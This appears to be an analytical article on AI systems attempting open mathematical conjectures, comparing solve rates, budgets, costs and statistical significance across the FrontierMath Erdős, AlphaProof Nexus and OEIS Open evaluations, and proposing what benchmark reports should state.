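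The repeated attempts are more informative about difficulty than the benchmark scores. Problems 74 and 126 were clearly easier for this model than the rest of the list. Of the 63 conjectures it never resolved, it attempted 56 between two and five times each, for a total of 172 failures. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the average chance of success in those attempts was below about 1.7%. The evidence about any single conjecture is weak, though, because even five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. Some of the 56 may therefore be no harder for the model than the Erdős–Sós conjecture.

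### Seventeen solutions by the end of October

Of the 17 conjectures solved by 29 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had already resolved five, so 12 were new. The benchmark's page by Adamczewski and Bloom still listed 17 on 23 November. Epoch AI updates the list by hand and warns that it may be incomplete.

Many of the solutions came from the unreleased model behind OpenAI's October results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this computation at $100 to $1,000, a range that includes the benchmark's limit of $300.

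These solutions don't count towards a benchmark score. OpenAI could publish a proof in ordinary language and formalize it later or not at all, while a model in the benchmark has to finish the Lean proof within its budget. OpenAI's average also covers only the problems on which the model produced a result.

The written proofs are less certain than those Comparator accepts. Within days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics.

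### Misjudged difficulty or greater ability?

A quarter of a list of problems that Bloom considered very hard had been solved in about two months. Either Bloom had overestimated their difficulty, AI systems had become much better, or both. There is good evidence for both explanations, but the evidence that AI systems improved is stronger.

The repeated attempts give some evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than the other four models at problems 74 and 126. It succeeded in all ten of its attempts at them, each time for less than $300, while the other models failed on both. Its two successes in the benchmark run should be excluded, because they are the reason for looking at these problems. The other eight attempts all succeeded, which implies a success rate of at least 69% with 95% confidence. If the other models were equally able, the probability that all eight of their attempts would fail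 is at most 0.31^8, or about 1 in 11,000. Differences in the setup of the extra attempts are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Misjudging the problems' difficulty can't explain it either, since all five models attempted the same statements.

Results on problems that Bloom did not choose also suggest greater ability. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math* page. The model behind the October release proved the result on the zeros of the zeta function, which the mathematician Tim Santens had regarded as "complete science fiction".

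Bloom also estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August 2026. If he applied the same standard to those problems as to the 68, an error in the standard would affect both counts, so it could not explain why the rate rose so sharply. But problems often look easier once someone has solved them, so he may have underrated the earlier solutions.

The evidence that Bloom misjudged difficulty is convincing for some problems. The proofs for problems 126 and 548 are short, and one disproof of problem 74 cost only $47. These problems were hard in the sense that people had missed the arguments for decades, but the solutions did not need elaborate new theory. The problems' reputations are therefore not evidence that the systems can now produce such theory.

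Search effort also contributed to the increase. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the unit distance problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system carried partial results and failed attempts forward and produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. The researchers ran it after OpenAI's announcement, so they knew a counterexample existed, and a draft is weaker evidence than a checked proof. Still, the run suggests that an older model can reach a deep idea if it searches long enough. Some of the 17 solutions may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model.

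Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- **Give older models more attempts at the solved conjectures.** The models in the September test finished training before any of the solutions appeared, so they can still provide a clean comparison. If GPT-5.5 solved several of the 17 with ten attempts each, effort would explain much of the increase. If it solved none, greater ability would be the better explanation.
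- **Test formalization separately.** A model could receive the published informal solution to a conjecture and try to write it in Lean for $300. If it failed, its earlier failure on the conjecture would be poor evidence that it couldn't find the idea.
- **Test a random sample of the other open Erdős problems.** The catalogue had 587 open problems that Bloom did not choose. If the same models solved these no more often than Bloom's selection, his choice did not pick out problems that are harder for AI. In December 2025 Myers proposed something similar for the whole Formal Conjectures collection, with a report of every success and failure.
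- **Ask experts to rank the remaining 51 conjectures now.** Bloom's list only separates the chosen problems from the rest. A ranking made before the solutions appear would show whether experts can predict which conjectures fall first, and hindsight could not influence it.

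## Budgets, repeated attempts and the meaning of a solve rate

A solve rate depends on the agent, the budget and the choice of problems as well as on the model. OEIS Open gives ordinary language models 492 of the conjectures used in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, and together the two projects give an idea of how much each factor matters.

### AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) compares several versions of AlphaProof Nexus. In the basic version, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro start from the same Lean file and work independently. Each edits its file, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. If a `sorry` remains when a session ends, the copy adds a comment with lessons from that session and starts a new one from there.

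In the full version, a copy can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. The copies share a pool of partial proofs. Lean doesn't measure how promising unfinished proofs are, so a cheaper model ranks them seven at a time, and the program converts these rankings into chess-style ratings. New sessions usually start from highly rated proofs.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version of the agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Formal Conjectures, with a limit of 3,000 sessions per statement. It resolved nine (2.5%) at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. In the failures they examined, the agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem, or relied on supposedly established results that don't exist.

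The cost of a few hundred dollars covers only the successes. If each of the 344 failures had also cost $300, the run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per resolved statement. The actual cost may be higher, because failed searches continued until they reached the limit.

The researchers then retested the different versions on the nine resolved statements. The basic version solved all nine. The full version cost a half to a fifth as much as the basic one on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on the others. With smaller Gemini models, the basic version solved none. On these statements, the choice of model therefore mattered more than the full version's added components.

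Repeated attempts showed that luck affected the results. With ten copies of Gemini working on problem 125, the basic version succeeded in one of ten attempts and the full version in five. On problem 152, the basic version succeeded in eight of ten attempts and the full version in only one. The full version had solved problem 152 in the original run, probably by luck. It may have missed other statements that it had a similar chance of resolving, and a second run on all 353 would probably resolve a somewhat different set.

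The basic version solved these nine statements, but its solve rate on all 353 is unknown because the researchers didn't test it on the other 344. It might have solved some that the full version missed.

### Nine statements, seven problems

The nine statements belong to seven Erdős problems.

| Problem | Statements resolved | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | One answer implies the other, and a third question remains open |
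| 26 | 1 | A variant by Tenenbaum; Ruzsa had already answered the original question |
| 125 | 1 | The original wording said "density" instead of "lower density" |
| 138 | 1 | A variant; the main problem remains open |
| 152 | 1 | None |
| 741 | 2 | One answer depends on the meaning of "density" |
| 846 | 1 | The result also follows from an earlier published argument |

The agent's solve rate of 2.5% (nine of 353) is correct for statements but not for separate problems, because the 353 statements include variants and parts of problems.

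Problem 138 shows how much easier a variant can be. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that any colouring of the numbers from 1 to N in red and blue contains k equally spaced numbers of one colour. For example, W(3) = 9. The version in FrontierMath Erdős says that W(k)^(1/k) tends to infinity, which means that W(k) eventually outgrows every exponential function. AlphaProof Nexus proved that the difference W(k + 1) − W(k) tends to infinity, with a short argument:

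1. Colour the numbers below W(k) so that no k equally spaced numbers have the same colour. Then add k more numbers one at a time. Colour each one red unless that would complete k + 1 equally spaced red numbers, and otherwise blue.
2. This fails only if some new number M would complete both a red sequence with spacing r and a blue one with spacing b. Each sequence must already contain an added number, so r and b are both less than k.
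3. The number M − rb then belongs to both sequences, so it would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible.

The colouring therefore always works, and W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k. This shows only that W(k) grows at least roughly as fast as k²/2, whereas the main problem is to prove that it grows faster than any exponential function.

### How the 492 conjectures were chosen

For a second run, Tsoukalas and colleagues collected 2,649 open conjectures from the OEIS. They used Gemini to select 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and good candidates for automated proof. A Gemini-based agent translated these into Lean, and they dropped eight because of a Lean upgrade. To check the translations, they required AlphaProof Nexus to prove the first few terms of each sequence before attempting the conjecture. It resolved 44 of the remaining 492 (9%).

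One conjecture from 2025 is that when 1², 2², …, n² are divided by n, the remainders add up to at most (n² − 1)/2. For n = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, below the limit of 12. Claude Fable 5 later proved the conjecture for $86, using advanced tools from number theory.

That proof came from OEIS Open, in which Adamczewski gave the 492 conjectures to general-purpose models in a plain agent loop. The agent has a command line, a text editor, a tool that reports its remaining budget, and access to Lean, Mathlib and other mathematical software. Adamczewski also drew a random sample of 100 conjectures for tests with a larger budget.

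| Model | All 492, up to $50 each | Random 100, up to $200 each |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | not tested | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 36–41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 36–41% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 28–29% |

The ranges cover three versions of the agent.

### Comparing 147 with 44

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus. Adamczewski suggests that giving a model simple tools may be better than prescribing how it should work. But the models differed as well as the agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, GPT-5.5 in April and Claude Opus 4.8 in May. Separating the effect of the model from that of the agent would require running the plain agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, or AlphaProof Nexus with Claude Opus 4.8. The result does show that a newer model can do better without the more elaborate agent.

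People reviewed all 44 of AlphaProof Nexus's results, but nobody systematically reviewed the 147. In the mailing-list discussion *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, Adamczewski (2026) advises scepticism about any conjecture that a model settled for less than $5, because the Lean statement may be faulty. One participant reported that a model had "disproved" a conjecture about positive whole numbers by taking n = 0.

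This advice applies to a large share of the successes. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together resolved 153 conjectures, at least 53 of them for about $3 or less. Some of these were probably easy, such as one about sums of the divisors of even perfect numbers, which was correctly proved for $3. A higher cost doesn't guarantee that the Lean statement is accurate, either. Antti Karttunen, who had proposed one of the conjectures, pointed out that its Lean version confused two sequences. One run disproved the faulty version for less than $1, but another cost $6.

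### From 30% to 44%

Adamczewski expects the best models to resolve about 216 of the 492 conjectures at $200 each, up from 147 at $50. The estimate of 216 comes from the sample of 100, and the two figures involve different models as well as different budgets. The published results make it possible to roughly separate the effects of model and budget.

| Conditions | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, $50, all 492 | 30% |
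| Claude Opus 4.8, $50, the sample of 100 | At least 35% |
| Claude Fable 5, the same sample, counting only successes that cost up to $50 | At most 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, $200, the same sample | 44% |

The second row follows because the two models both resolved 35 of the conjectures in the sample. The third row leaves out six of Claude Fable 5's successes, which cost between $56 and $130.

So the sample seems to have been somewhat easier than the full set, which accounts for at least five points of the rise. The larger budget accounts for about six, and the newer model for at most three. The split is approximate, because Claude Fable 5 might have worked differently if it had been told it had only $50. On the same 100 conjectures, the newer model and larger budget together added at most nine successes. The same increase on the full set would bring the total to about 190, not 216.

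### Ten points for ten times the money

Adamczewski found that solve rates rise by roughly ten percentage points each time spending per conjecture increases tenfold. As a formula, increasing the budget from B₀ to B adds about

10 × log₁₀(B/B₀)

percentage points. Going from $50 to $200 should therefore add 10 × log₁₀(4), or about six points, which agrees with the six successes above $50. Doubling the budget adds about three.

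This pattern probably arises because the cost of solving a conjecture varies enormously. If similar numbers of conjectures cost $1 to $10, $10 to $100 and $100 to $1,000 to solve, each tenfold increase in budget allows a similar number of additional conjectures to be solved.

Each additional success therefore costs more. Suppose a model resolves 216 of the 492 conjectures with a budget of $200 per conjecture, and the pattern continues up to $2,000. It would resolve another 49 but also spend an extra $1,800 on each of the 227 it still couldn't resolve. Each additional success would cost between $8,000 and $10,000. This is an extrapolation, since Adamczewski tested budgets only up to $200. The pattern must also end eventually, because a solve rate can't exceed 100%.

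More money can pay for a longer attempt or more attempts. A longer attempt can do better than several independent ones if the agent learns from its failures, or worse if it keeps pursuing a bad idea. A report should therefore state both the size of the budget and how the agent spent it.

### The cost of a success and the cost of an attempt

Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts on OEIS Open cost an average of $10, with a maximum of $47. It failed on another 345 conjectures, usually after spending the full $50 budget. If every failure cost $50, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per resolved conjecture.

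GPT-5.5's successful attempts were cheaper, at $6 on average, but there were only about 128 of them, and the same calculation gives $148 per resolved conjecture. GPT-5.5 therefore looks more expensive once failed attempts are counted. Failed attempts raise the cost even more in FrontierMath Erdős, where each of the two successful attempts cost less than $250 but Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of a resolution at roughly $10,000.

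The average cost of a successful proof also depends on the budget. A $50 limit excludes every proof that would have cost more, so raising the limit can increase the average cost even if the model is just as efficient.

### Which differences are large enough to matter

A solve rate of 147 out of 492 (29.9%) has a standard error of √(0.299 × 0.701/492), or 2.1 percentage points, and a rough 95% range of 26% to 34%. A solve rate of 44 out of 100 has a standard error of 5.0 points and a rough 95% range of 34% to 54%.

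Claude Fable 5 scored 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43%, a difference of one conjecture, which is too small to rank them. When two models attempt the same problems, one must solve at least six more than the other for the difference to be statistically significant. If the models were given separate random sets, each would need to attempt about 19,000 conjectures to establish a one-point difference, far more than the 2,649 in the original collection.

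The four-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the full set is stronger evidence of a real difference than their overlapping 95% ranges suggest, because both models attempted the same conjectures. Adamczewski's experiments settled only 160 conjectures in total. So, allowing for the few results that depend on the checker, GPT-5.5 can have resolved at most about 18 that Claude Opus 4.8 missed, while Claude Opus 4.8 resolved about 37 that GPT-5.5 missed. Two equally good models would produce such an uneven split only about one time in fifty.

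### Access to 476,000 papers

Adamczewski also tested whether three models did better with access to the mathematical literature, using the same offline collection of papers up to 2022 as FrontierMath Erdős. In a separate test, the same models used a more elaborate agent that could delegate tasks, keep notes between steps and maintain a to-do list. Neither change improved the scores on the sample of 100.

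The result suggests that the papers contained few solutions that the models could look up and translate. Web access raised scores much more in the OpenFrontiers tests, where solutions were available online. But many of the OEIS conjectures date from after 2022, so the papers were unlikely to contain direct answers to them. An improvement of a few points would also be too small to detect with 100 conjectures.

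The experiment provides little evidence of how much the models relied on memory. They had probably learned from many of the papers in the collection during training, so even the agent without the collection could draw on them. A test of recall would have to vary what a model had learned, for example by comparing versions trained with and without certain papers. But the models can't have memorized AlphaProof Nexus's solutions, because their training ended before Tsoukalas and colleagues published them.

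### What kind of conjectures these are

The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of the conjectures in OEIS Open, and 126 other people proposed nearly all the rest. For 47% of the conjectures, the OEIS entry for the sequence lists no links or references. Adamczewski concludes that most have probably received little attention. References are an imperfect measure of attention, because a paper about a sequence may not mention the conjecture.

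The concentration also makes the standard error less reliable. Conjectures by one person are often similar, so one argument may work for several of them. If the conjectures came in groups of four that a model either solved entirely or missed entirely, 492 conjectures would provide only as much information as 123 independent ones, and the standard error of Claude Opus 4.8's score would double to 4.1 points.

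The choice of problems can affect the solve rate far more than the budget does. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of the OEIS sample with up to $200 per conjecture, but none of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős with up to $300. A solve rate such as "44% of open conjectures" is therefore meaningless without the name of the collection.

### What a report has to state

Epoch AI's page for FrontierMath Erdős gives most of the conditions a reader needs: the number of attempts, the limits on money and time, the agent's tools, the lack of network access, the prices used to calculate spending, and the standard error.

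For scores to be comparable, a report should state:

- **The system.** This means the exact version of the model, the agent, its tools, and any access to papers or the web.
- **The limits and the number of attempts.** If a model had several attempts, the report should say whether the score is an average or counts every problem solved at least once.
- **The full cost, including failures.** OpenAI's announcement of ten results lacked this, as Willison noted. Token counts are useful as well, because prices change. A system with several parts should include all of them: the costs that Tsoukalas and colleagues compare leave out AlphaProof, which added about $60 per problem.
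- **The problem set.** A report should identify the release, explain how the builders chose the problems, and say whether it counts statements or whole problems.
- **The checking.** This includes the program that accepted the proofs and whether anyone compared the Lean statements with the original problems.
- **The result and cost for each problem.** These let readers compare two systems on the same problems and estimate what either would have scored with a smaller budget.
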